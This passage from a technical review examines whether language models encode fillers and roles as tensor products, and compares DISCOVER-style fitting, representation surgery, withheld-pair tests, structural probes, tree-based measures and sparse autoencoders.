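The 61% comes from sentences such as "The miner stops the professor who advises the careful ambassador." The edit was meant for sentences such as "The miner who the professor stops advises the careful ambassador", where it moves "careful" from the object into a clause that modifies the subject. The first sentence has no such clause, but GPT-OSS still usually moved "careful" to "professor", which is where the edit would put it if it followed linear position.

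McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits depend on structure, not only on linear position. The evidence is very clear for prepositional phrases. For relative clauses, structure alone can't explain the four exceptions, so the fitted roles probably also contain some information about linear position. Elsewhere in the paper, they consider it plausible that networks sometimes combine structural and linear roles. The control covers only adjectives in two grammar tasks, so it doesn't establish whether edits depend on structure in question formation or the other domains.

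### What a 90% success rate means

An average of 90.3% is far above what random disruption would produce. In most of the tasks, GPT-OSS has to write one particular number, list or sentence, and an edit with no effect would leave the old answer unchanged. Syllogisms are an exception because they have only four possible answers, so a disrupted model could pick the right one by chance. The mismatched edits in the control also show that adding an arbitrary fitted vector usually isn't enough to produce the right answer.

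The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-OSS's answers depend on contributions in its vectors that the fitted pairs approximate, at least for problems built from these templates. The success rate can't settle the philosophical question of whether this makes a constituent a cause in its own right.

McCoy and colleagues take the remaining 10% as a sign that GPT-OSS does not treat its constituents exactly as a symbolic system would. That may be true, but an edit can also fail because the fitted vectors are inaccurate or the hand-written roles are slightly wrong. Some failures may have nothing to do with the edit, since GPT-OSS makes mistakes, especially on syllogisms, even with its own vectors. Sorting the failures by the answer GPT-OSS gave would help to separate these causes. If it often gave the old answer, some trace of the old word or role probably survived, whereas answers that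 fit neither input would mean the edit probably disturbed something else.

### Vectors the network would not produce

An edited vector combines the formula's approximation of a new input's vector with the part of the old input's vector that the formula doesn't capture, and there may be no input for which the network would compute the result. The network's response could therefore be misleading in two ways. The network might fail only because it wasn't trained on such combinations, even if it normally uses the pair. Or the edit might change the output through a part of the network that plays little role in normal processing.

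The second danger is probably smaller here than for methods that search for successful edits. The fitting minimizes the distance to the network's own vectors, so the difference between the fitted pairs for Z and U approximates the average change in those vectors when one letter replaces the other. This keeps the edit close to how the vectors normally vary. But the average change can include several components that always occur together, and a successful edit doesn't show which of them affects the output.

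Researchers could check how unusual an edited vector is by running the network on the new input and comparing the two vectors. The distance between the edited vector for Q M U and the real one equals the distance between the two leftovers. If this distance is small compared with the usual distance between the vectors for different lists, the edited vector is close to one the network would produce anyway. In GPT-OSS, researchers could make the same comparison at every layer and token after changing a filler, but moving a word also shifts the positions of tokens, so they would first have to match up the tokens of the two sentences.

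Even if surgery always succeeded, that would not show whether the network builds its pairs by a general rule. Surgery tests only whether the vectors for the pairs are added together, so it would work just as well in a network with an unrelated vector for every pair.

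## Testing fillers in positions the analysis never saw

Even if the formula fits well and surgery succeeds, the network might still use a lookup table in which "cats as subject" and "cats as object" are unrelated entries. McCoy and colleagues test this by fitting the formula without certain filler-position pairs, then evaluating it on inputs that contain them.

The analysis is fitted without these pairs of filler and position, but the network's own training included all of them. The test therefore concerns how the network's vectors are organised, not how it handles unfamiliar input.

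### Predicting a missing pair

The earlier example with two-letter lists, where A = 1 and B = 2, shows how a formula can predict a pair it has never seen. If we add C = 3, the letters contribute the following vectors to the encoding:

| Letter | In first place | In second place |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (2, −2) | (2, 2) |
| C | (3, −3) | left out of the fitting |

In first place, C lies as far beyond B as B lies beyond A. A formula with one number per letter must also space the letters evenly in second place, so it predicts (3, 3) for C, which is correct. If the network used a lookup table, C in second place could have any value, such as (−4, 0.5), and the other five entries would not help predict it.

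The formula makes this prediction only because its letter and position vectors have too few numbers to give each pair its own column in W. With three numbers per letter and two per position, it could do so, as in the degenerate fits described earlier, and no training example would determine the column for "C in second place". The prediction would then be arbitrary even if the network followed the rule perfectly.

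McCoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty, called L2,1 regularisation, that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. They arrange the filler vectors as the columns of a matrix, so that each row holds one dimension. The penalty is the sum of the lengths of the rows, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Here are two ways to encode two fillers:

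```
one shared dimension        one dimension each

      3  4                        3  0
      0  0                        0  4

penalty: 5 + 0 = 5          penalty: 3 + 4 = 7
```

The squared numbers add up to 25 in both matrices, but the penalty is lower when the fillers share a dimension. The same kind of penalty applies to the role vectors. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalties count relative to the error of the fit. The researchers chose λ using one set of withheld pairs and ran the final test on another.

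### How well guessing would do

McCoy and colleagues compare the results with the best score they think possible if the network does not combine fillers and roles by a rule. In their example, the list is A M C D Q W, and the fitting never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The formula can place M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three letters for three places. These can go in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, only one of them right, so the baseline is 1/6, or about 17%. For n withheld pairs it is 1/n!, or 50% for two pairs, 4.2% for four and 0.8% for five.

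This baseline favors the lookup table because it assumes that the decoder can identify the leftover letters. If the decoder had to guess each of the three letters from the whole alphabet, it would get all three right once in 17,576 attempts on average. With a single withheld pair, the baseline is 100% because the one leftover letter can go in only one place. Only inputs with several withheld pairs are therefore informative.

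Beating the baseline slightly would not be strong evidence for tensor products, because a formula that captured only that C belongs near the middle would also do better than a random order. Scores near 100% are much harder to explain this way.

### Two networks with known structure

McCoy and colleagues checked that the test can detect a lookup table by applying it to two networks. One was the network mentioned earlier, which they built with an unrelated vector for each letter in each position. The other had an encoder that computes tensor product representations. They left both encoders at their random starting values and trained only the decoders, which learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy in all ten runs.

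The formula fitted both networks well on familiar filler-position pairs. On lists with withheld pairs, it still worked for the tensor product encoder but failed completely for the lookup table.

The researchers froze the encoders because training can make even a lookup table systematic. If training had made the table's entries follow a general rule, the formula could have predicted the missing ones. Passing the test therefore shows that a network's vectors follow a rule, but not that the network applies the rule when it computes them. The two controls are also extreme cases, so testing a network whose vectors are partly systematic and partly arbitrary would help show what an intermediate score means.

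### Results for trained networks

For the letter networks, the researchers withheld A from first place, B from second, and so on up to F from sixth. They also withheld the same letters from the corresponding places counted from the end (F, for example, never came last), so the fitting could not learn about a withheld letter and position through the other way of counting. They used B and E to choose λ, and used the other four letters for the final test.

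In eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, average accuracy was well above the baseline when the lists contained several withheld pairs. It stayed close to 100% in some of these combinations but varied a lot between runs in others.

For language models, the researchers used rigid templates, such as lists of exactly five nouns. If a network mixes grammatical and linear roles, a sentence with "doctor" in the subject's usual position but in another grammatical role could provide information about "doctor" as subject. Fixed templates prevent this, but they make the test narrower. In the middle layers of all seven LLMs, the formula for the full stop's vector did far better than the baseline, but at the first layer it sometimes did no better.

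The following scores come from the pairs the researchers used to choose λ, so they may slightly overstate performance. For the LLMs other than GPT-OSS, every noun in the list was in a position where it had never appeared during fitting.

| Network and task | Withheld pairs per input | Baseline | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 2 | 50% | 77% | 98% |
| GRU, interleaving | 2 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
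| Bottleneck Transformer, interleaving | 2 | 50% | 54% | 97% |
| Gemma-3, noun lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1, noun lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| OLMo-2, noun lists | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |

The noun lists give the most impressive result. It depends entirely on the penalty, which pushes the formula toward fewer dimensions, but this is not a serious objection because the penalty cannot change the network's vectors. If those vectors were unrelated, using fewer dimensions would not help the formula predict the missing ones.

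The standard Transformer that interleaves letters is one exception. Its average score in the final test was not well above the baseline, even though it scored 100% on lists with the two pairs used to choose λ. Particular letters or positions may be the cause. Repeating the test with other letters withheld from the same positions would help to check this.

The other exception is arithmetic in GPT-OSS. Guessing should score above 50% here, because swapping the first two numbers in 3 * 6 + 2 leaves the answer unchanged, so 43% is a clear failure. The test's design may be the cause, since the researchers withheld three of the ten digits in each position from the fitting, compared with only 20 of 300 nouns in each position of the noun lists. But GPT-OSS may also encode numbers less systematically than words, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. GPT-OSS scored well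 above the baseline on its other five tasks.

### When the network itself lacks the combination

These results seem to conflict with a long record of networks failing on combinations withheld from their own training. Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recurrent networks on such combinations in *Generalization without Systematicity*, using the SCAN commands. The networks got up to 99.8% of commands right when the split between training and test was random. In another split, they were trained on "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every kind of command for verbs such as "run" and "walk". The best network then got 1.2% right when tested on commands such as "jump twice".

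The same experiment with "turn left" reached 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the outputs. The action TURN-LEFT also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it combined with other actions, whereas JUMP occurred only by itself.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, brought the question closer to English. Their networks translate sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. In training, "hedgehog" occurs in a sentence only once, as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test contains sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Transformers and LSTMs got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right but only 16% to 35% across 21 kinds of new combination. A follow-up gave the networks 100 training sentences for each such word instead of one:

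| New combination | Training sentences | Transformer | Two-way LSTM | One-way LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun used as object | 1 | 31% | 5% | 18% |
| Subject noun used as object | 100 | 86% | 93% | 91% |
| "On the table" and similar phrases, moved from object to subject | Not applicable | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The networks can thus learn to handle a familiar noun in a new role if they have seen the noun often enough. They failed completely when the structure was new. For example, after training in which phrases like "on the table" modified only objects, they failed on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. Part of this failure may be due to the benchmark, because *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the logical formulas strongly affect scores.

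### Where language models stand now

These figures come from earlier, small networks that learned only the task in question. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many newer methods solve SCAN and COGS almost perfectly, but with extra training data or special architectures that nobody has shown to scale. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), Transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new templates, while a purpose-built model given a specification of the grammar reached 99.59%.

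Another approach, meta-learning, trains a network on many small artificial languages so that it can learn the rules of a new one from a few examples. Its success is disputed. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) re-examined a prominent case and found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used rule combinations that had already appeared in training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports that slight changes to the training data can produce plainly unsystematic networks.

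Large language models are harder to assess because their training data contains words like "hedgehog" and "jump" in every grammatical role. A high score on COGS would therefore not show that a model can handle a new filler-role pair. Invented words avoid this problem. *DecompSR* (2025) gave models spatial reasoning problems in English and in a nonsense vocabulary, and the prompt introduced the nonsense words by showing the same examples in both versions. On one-step problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 99% in English to 37% in the nonsense vocabulary, and o4-mini's fell from 99% to 51%. The models also had to infer the meanings of the nonsense words, so the drop does not measure composition alone. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

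Other findings are mixed. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) concludes from a survey of earlier studies that LLMs do not reliably generalize as people do, but it cites work in which models did very well on COGS when prompted to break the problem into parts. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that models can tell from a new verb's use in one construction whether it also fits a related one. Its own experiments used invented verbs that the models had seen in neither construction, and found no sign that the models could infer from a verb's meaning which of the constructions it fits. The results for small networks do not show that current LLMs cannot handle new combinations, but there is little evidence that they do so reliably.

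### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional vectors only for combinations that appear in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that stores one vector per word in a table. Training adjusts the vectors so that king − man + woman is close to queen. (Later work has questioned such analogies, and McCoy and colleagues assume them only for the sake of argument.) If "queen" never appeared in the training text, its vector would not be adjusted, and the analogy would fail for that word even though the other vectors remained systematic.

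The thought experiment shows that vectors can be systematic even when the system that produces them fails on new combinations, but not that this happens in the networks above. Unlike a table, an encoder computes the vector for every input with the same weights, so what it learns about other nouns as objects could also apply to "hedgehog".

The SCAN experiments offer some direct evidence. Lake and Baroni compared encodings by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a network trained on many commands containing "run", the nearest encoding to "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73. For "jump", which appeared in training only by itself, the nearest was "run", at 0.15. "Jump twice" was also isolated, with no cosine above 0.19. When "jump" appeared in training as freely as the other verbs, its encoding was close to theirs.

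This fits the suggestion but refines it slightly. The network saw the command "jump" by itself very often in training, yet the word's vector was out of line too. The network therefore lacked a usable vector for the word, not merely the pairing of "jump" with a new role. The COGS results support this reading. "Hedgehog" never occurred as an object, even when there were 100 training sentences about hedgehogs, and the networks still got most of the new sentences right. They could not have done this with a rule that covered only the combinations seen in training. More likely, a network has to see a word in enough different contexts before its vector lines up with those of similar words, and it can then handle new roles fairly easily. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) likewise ties generalization to how the parts are distributed in the training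 data.

The conflict with the withheld-pair test then looks smaller. The fitting data never included C in third place, but they included it in many other positions, and so provided far more information about C than the network learned about "jump".

Alternatively, the encoder may produce a suitable vector that the decoder cannot use. The contrast between "jump" and "turn left" suggests this, because the networks did well when the decoder had been trained to produce the action in other outputs. But the low cosines suggest that the encoder is at least partly responsible.

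*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) claims, as its title states, a link between structure in a network's representations and its behaviour. For individual pairs, researchers could look for such a link with the tools they already have:

1. Train a network that never sees certain nouns as objects, but sees each of them as a subject in many sentences.
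2. Fit the formula to its encodings of the training sentences, and use it to predict the vectors for sentences with these nouns as objects.
3. Compare the predictions with the vectors that the encoder computes for the same sentences.
4. Give the predicted vectors to the decoder.

If McCoy and colleagues are right, the encoder's vectors should be far from the vectors the formula predicts, and the decoder should do better with the predicted vectors than with the encoder's. If the two sets of vectors agree and the answers are still wrong, the decoder is causing the errors. Repeating the experiment with fewer and fewer sentences per noun would show whether the encoder's vectors move further from the predictions as the network's accuracy falls.

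## Comparison with probes, tree measures and sparse autoencoders

Most research on structure inside neural networks starts from the network's vectors and reads some property out of them, such as the subject of a sentence or the shape of its parse tree. McCoy and colleagues call this decoding. DISCOVER, by contrast, is an encoding method, because it starts from the symbols and tries to rebuild the vectors.

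Predicting symbols from a vector and predicting the vector from symbols can give very different impressions of the same network. Suppose a vector has 1,000 numbers that all vary equally, and ten of them encode the subject of the sentence while the other 990 are unrelated to it. A probe trained to name the subject could be right every time, yet a formula that predicts the vector from the subject alone would have an R² of about 0.01. The probe's accuracy doesn't reveal that the subject leaves about 99% of the vector's variance unexplained.

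Encoding requires researchers to specify everything the vector is supposed to contain. A probe needs labels for only one property, so researchers can easily train it on newspaper text. This is probably one reason the DISCOVER experiments on LLMs use sentences from templates, while work on the syntax of real sentences relies mostly on probes.

### Trees as distances

The best-known probe for syntax is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, applied to two language models of the time, ELMo and BERT. It uses dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on the verb:

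```
cats --- chase --- dogs
```

The tree distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "cats" is 1 from "chase" and 2 from "dogs". The probe multiplies every word's vector by the same matrix B and computes a squared distance:

d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

Training adjusts only B until these squared distances match the tree distances in a large set of parsed sentences. If B sends "cats" to (1, 0), "chase" to (0, 0) and "dogs" to (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 between "chase" and each of the other words, and 2 between "cats" and "dogs", the same as in the tree.

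Squaring the distances is essential because ordinary distances cannot fit every tree. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the others. For ordinary distances to match these counts, the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of dependents, which is impossible. Squared distances match them if the dependents lie one unit from the verb in three perpendicular directions. More generally, squared distances fit any tree exactly if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) both follow *A Structural Probe* in using 64 dimensions, which is enough to fit the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words exactly.

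Researchers recover a tree from the distances by finding the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between the tree and a word not yet in it. The usual score is the share of links in the reference parse that the recovered tree also contains. A ten-word sentence has nine links, so a tree with seven of them right scores 78%.

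Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, and concluded that the vectors' geometry implicitly contains entire syntax trees. A post about the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, calls the extent of the match surprising.

The probe's target doesn't capture who did what to whom, because the distances between the words are the same in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also studies the Polar Probe, which extends the probe to predict the direction and grammatical label of each link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* keeps the original probe but scores each grammatical relation separately, since a good overall score could hide a relation that the probe nearly always misses.

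A high probe score concerns only a small part of the vectors. In GPT-OSS, whose vectors have 2,880 numbers, 64 directions would be about 2% of the space. The probe compares the vectors of separate words, so its success doesn't conflict with the finding that word-order roles do better than syntactic roles at the full stop.

### Does the probe find syntax or learn it?

Researchers train the probe on parsed sentences, so it might learn something about parsing that the network never represented as a tree. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task, in which they assign an arbitrary label to each word in the vocabulary and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so a high score means the probe is flexible enough to memorise them. A probe that does well on syntax and badly on the control task gives better evidence about the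 network than one that does well on both.

This favours simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued for using the most accurate probe available, because a weak probe gives a poor estimate of how much information about syntax the vectors contain. They also pointed out that a network's vectors cannot contain more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself does. The dispute is partly about which question to ask. For LLMs, Nikolaou and colleagues' proof makes it almost trivial that the information is present, so it is more interesting to ask how easily a simple operation can extract it.

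Even a linear probe can exploit shortcuts. "Eat" and "cheese" are often directly linked by a dependency, so a probe could place them close together without analyzing the sentence. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences that were grammatical but made no sense. Probes trained on ordinary text did worse on these sentences for every language model tested, though in most cases still better than the baselines. Some of the probes' original success therefore seems to have come from meaning. But the language models had also learned from ordinary text, so the nonsense may have disrupted their analysis as well as the probes'.

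*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* trains a structural probe for each layer and uses it to measure how the distance between two words changes between versions of a sentence. The changes are roughly 0.1 to 0.5, against a typical distance of 2 to 3. Words in a dependency tree are always a whole number of links apart, so a shift of 0.3 can't simply mean that a word has moved to another place in the tree. It may reflect a finer syntactic distinction, as the study's theory would predict, or a difference in meaning or word choice that comes with the construction.

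### Measures that start from a tree

McCoy and colleagues mention several earlier methods that, like theirs, relate a whole space of vectors to a symbolic structure. The closest relative is the tree reconstruction error that Jacob Andreas proposed in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019). The researcher supplies a tree for each input and a rule ∗ for combining two vectors. A fitting procedure then finds one vector for each basic part, so that combining them along the tree comes as close as possible to the network's vectors:

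ĥ(part) = a fitted vector, and ĥ(left, right) = ĥ(left) ∗ ĥ(right)

The tree reconstruction error is the remaining distance between h and ĥ. For example, suppose a network encodes four phrases with one number each, and ∗ is addition.

| Phrase | Network A | Network B | Best sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| black cat | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| black dog | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| white cat | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| white dog | 4 | 8 | 7 |

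In network A, "black" always adds 3 more than "white" and "dog" 2 more than "cat", so the error is 0. In network B, the value of "white" depends on the animal, so even the best sum is off by 1 for every phrase. When Andreas applied the measure to vectors for two-word phrases, the errors tended to be larger for phrases people considered less literal.

If the combining rule is a linearly transformed tensor product and the distance is squared error, the fit is essentially the one DISCOVER performs. The general measure is weak because its result depends on the rule. Addition ignores order, so it would make a network that encodes order look less compositional than it is, while a sufficiently flexible rule could reproduce any vectors. The 2026 paper on representational homomorphism is named for the same basic idea, since a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves how parts combine.

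Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating Neural and Symbolic Representations of Language*, avoid choosing a combining rule. They compare similarities instead:

1. Compute how similar the network's vectors are for every pair of sentences in a sample.
2. Compute how similar the parse trees are for the same pairs, using a tree kernel, which counts the fragments two trees share.
3. Correlate the two sets of similarities.

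A sample of 200 sentences gives 19,900 pairs. This basic version involves no training, so no probe can learn the task. Chrupała and Alishahi also offer a version that uses regression, which can give more weight to informative comparisons. They first tested both versions on an artificial language of arithmetic expressions, where the methods behaved as expected, and then applied them to English.

The correlation is weak evidence of how a vector encodes a tree. Long sentences tend to have different trees from short ones, so a network whose vectors mainly reflected length could show a positive correlation. Ruling this out requires comparing sentences of the same length. If syntax occupies only a small part of the vector, the rest can mask it in the basic version of the method.

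Murty and colleagues (2023) use Tree Projections to measure how tree-like a network's computation is. In a strictly tree-like network, the vector for "chase dogs" would depend only on the words in that phrase. They therefore compute each phrase's vector twice, once in its sentence and once with attention to the rest of the sentence blocked, and measure how much it changes. They then search for the binary tree whose phrase vectors change least overall.

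"Cats chase dogs" has two possible binary trees. Suppose the vector for "chase dogs" changes by 0.2 when the network can also attend to "cats", while the vector for "cats chase" changes by 0.9 when it can also attend to "dogs". The method then chooses (cats (chase dogs)), the tree with the smaller change. To score how tree-like the network is, the method subtracts the chosen tree's change from the average change for random trees. Here the average over both trees is 0.55, so the score is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35.

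Murty and colleagues found that Transformers became more tree-like as they trained on three tasks, and that the trees Tree Projections chose sometimes matched those of a supervised parser. More tree-like models also did better on tests of compositional generalization, a link between internal structure and behaviour that DISCOVER has not yet established. In Smolensky's recursive tensor products, a phrase has the same internal encoding wherever it occurs, which is the property Tree Projections measure. But many other encodings have this property too, and the method does not identify what the phrase's vector contains. It also counts every effect of context as a departure from the tree, although readers need context to tell whether "the bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river.

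*Derivational Probing* uses structural probes to study how trees are constructed as syntactic information builds up from layer to layer. Murty and colleagues change what the network can compute by blocking attention, whereas layer-by-layer probing only observes the computation. The probing results are therefore subject to the doubts about what a structural probe learns.

### Features without roles

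A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds whole vectors, but without a hypothesis about what they contain. It is a small network with two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step computes a list of feature values z from the network's vector h, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second step adds up one vector per active feature to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping most features at zero. A common variant, the top-k SAE, allows only the k largest values to be active. The Golden Gate Bridge component mentioned at the beginning came from an SAE.

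SAEs are practical for ordinary text because researchers don't have to say in advance which features to look for. Researchers still have to work out afterwards what each feature means, and McCoy and colleagues consider the result usually only partly interpretable. A larger problem for studying structure is that the features form a plain list, in which "cats" as subject and "cats" as object would be separate entries, like the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas describe.

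### Building the tools from one formula

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy argue that several of these tools work because the vectors are tensor products, and that each tool detects a different part of this structure. To support this, they fit the tensor product formula to a network and use the fitted values to construct additive analogies, linear probes, SAEs and activation patches. If they are right, the constructed tools should work about as well as the usual ones.

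The formula predicts that swapping one filler shifts the vector by the same amount in any context. Zhang and McCoy tested this with analogies. They took lists A and D that differ in one to three positions, and lists B and C that differ in the same way but otherwise share nothing with A and D. They then computed A − B + C from the networks' own vectors. The list whose vector was most similar to the result was D in 99.2% of cases.

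Earlier tests of word analogies often excluded the input words from the possible answers, which made the task easier. Zhang and McCoy leave A, B and C in, but the possible answers are only the lists used in the analogies, and most of these have little in common with D. Adding every list that differs from D in a single position would make the test harder. The sentence version is closer to this harder test because it ranks D against every sentence the template allows, including those that differ from D by one word.

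In the constructed version, the formula supplies the shift from B to C, so the network only has to process A. This version did as well as or better than the ordinary analogies on both lists and sentences. A likely reason is that every real vector contains a part that the formula misses. The ordinary analogy combines three such parts, while the constructed one includes only the part from A. For ModernBERT, the shifts between analogous sentences had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the formula's prediction.

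**Linear probes.** A linear probe gives each possible answer a score that is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, and chooses the answer with the highest score. Unbinding also consists of weighted sums. To score how well a filler f matches the role r, Zhang and McCoy undo the linear transformation, unbind the role and take the inner product with f:

score(f, r) = f · (T u_r), where T is the table recovered from W⁺(h − b)

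Here W⁺ is the approximate inverse of W and u_r is the unbinding vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one set of weights.

The sentences from the beginning show how this works. With W and b left out, "cats chase dogs" was (1, 0, 1, 1) and "dogs chase cats" was (1, 1, 1, 0), and the unbinding vector for the subject was (1, −1). Multiplying each noun's vector by this unbinding vector gives the weights of a probe for the subject:

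```
                            cats chase dogs     dogs chase cats
                             (1, 0, 1, 1)        (1, 1, 1, 0)
cats: (1, −1, 0, 0)               1                   0
dogs: (0, 0, 1, −1)               0                   1
```

In both cases, the noun with the higher score is the correct subject. To get a probe for the object, we keep the noun vectors and replace (1, −1) with the object's unbinding vector, (0, 1).

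For the six networks that copy or reverse lists, one fitted formula per network provides the probes for all six positions. The table averages their accuracy over the positions:

| Network | Task | Trained probes | Constructed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Copying | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Plain | Reversal | 100% | 98.5% |
| GRU | Copying | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| GRU | Reversal | 89.1% | 86.0% |
| LSTM | Copying | 92.8% | 90.1% |
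| LSTM | Reversal | 83.0% | 81.5% |

Some individual gaps are larger than the averages. For the fifth number in the copying LSTM, the trained probe reaches 85% and the constructed one 72%. For the first number in the reversing LSTM, the constructed probe does better, at 76% against 66%. Both probes are linear, so training should be able to find weights at least as good as the constructed ones. The trained probe's lower score suggests that five passes through the training data were not enough, and that better-trained probes would widen the average gap. In the sentence models, the constructed probes are nearly perfect for EmbeddingGemma, but for ModernBERT the subject probe drops from 99% to 90%.

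The constructed probes also fail in much the same places as the trained ones. In the reversing GRU, both probes have the same trouble with the first number and get nearly all of the last numbers right. This network's decoder writes the last number first, so the numbers it writes soonest are the easiest to read. That would fit the onion arrangement found by Csordás and colleagues, in which a decoder strips off one element at a time, although nobody has tested these networks for it.

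The same score can serve as a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The constructed SAE has one feature for each word in each role, whose value is score(f, r), with negative scores set to zero. The sentence template gives 77 subject features, 77 object features and 5 verb features, 159 in total. An approximate inverse of the encoder's weights then turns the features back into a vector.

Zhang and McCoy measure the quality of a feature as the probability that it is more active for a sentence that contains its word and role than for one that doesn't, so chance is 50%. The table compares constructed and top-k SAEs and adds the R² of the fitted formula itself:

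| Model | Formula R² | Constructed SAE R² | Top-k SAE R² | Constructed SAE quality | Top-k SAE quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 99.8% | 72.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.916 | 0.968 | 0.989 | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.979 | 99.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.993 | 0.971 | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.644 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 99.3% | 94.0% |
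| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.742 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 99.9% | 97.9% |

The quality scores favour the constructed SAEs because their features come with the right labels, while a top-k SAE has to learn its features without them. SAEs that Zhang and McCoy trained with the same labels scored between 97% and 100%.

The R² values for the three LLMs need careful interpretation. For OLMo-2, the formula explains 64% of the variance, but the SAE built from it explains 98% because it receives the network's actual vector. If "actor" is represented more strongly in one sentence's vector than in another's, its feature can take a higher value, whereas the formula can only treat "actor" as present or absent. The high R² therefore shows that the 159 features span most of the space in which these vectors vary, but not that the vectors follow the formula, since the formula's own predictions miss about a third of the variance.

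In the activation patching task, OLMo-2 completes a passive sentence, as in "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where it should answer "actor". An ordinary patch takes one token's vector at one layer from a run with "linguist" in place of "actor" and copies it into the original run. The researchers then measure how far the answer shifts towards "linguist".

According to the formula, the two vectors differ by

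W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

so Zhang and McCoy compute this difference from the fitted formula and leave out the second run. Repeating this for 14 tokens and every layer, they found a correlation of 0.9998 with the effects of ordinary patching in OLMo-2. It was just as close to 1 in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS.

A patch has a strong effect in only a few places, mainly at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. So much of the comparison is probably between small numbers, which makes a high correlation and a low average error easier to reach. Still, the formula reproduces where the effect occurs and how large it is. This is the only one of the four comparisons that involves a language model's answers.

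### Probes with tensor products built in

Researchers can also build tensor products into a probe. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) did this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* for OthelloGPT, an eight-layer Transformer trained on the moves of 20 million Othello games. The model receives only lists of moves, such as D3 and E3, but earlier researchers had used linear probes to read the positions of the pieces on the board from its vectors.

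Each of the 64 squares is empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent. Ordinary linear probes need a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations. The tensor product probe instead has a vector for each square (the role) and one for each of the three states (the filler). It turns the network's vector h into a table B = M(h), where M is a learned linear map, and computes

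score(square, state) = r_square · (B f_state)

With square vectors of 52 numbers and state vectors of 2, it decoded 99% of squares correctly from the seventh layer, using 56,582 parameters. The linear probes also reached 99%, but used 98,304 parameters.

This accuracy alone is weak evidence of how OthelloGPT encodes the board. Lee and colleagues also trained their probe on artificial vectors in which every combination of square and state had its own random vector. The probe reached 99% there too, although combinations with the same square or state had no component in common. As they point out, a probe with square vectors of 64 numbers merely rewrites the 192 linear directions. With 52 numbers, it has to compress them, but only slightly.

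To test whether the probe had found more than a general way to save parameters, they compressed the linear probes with singular value decomposition, a standard method of approximating a matrix. With the same number of parameters, the compressed probes reached only 85%. The comparison favours the tensor product probe because it was trained directly to give correct answers, while the compression only kept the weights close to the originals. Training a compressed linear probe from scratch would be fairer.

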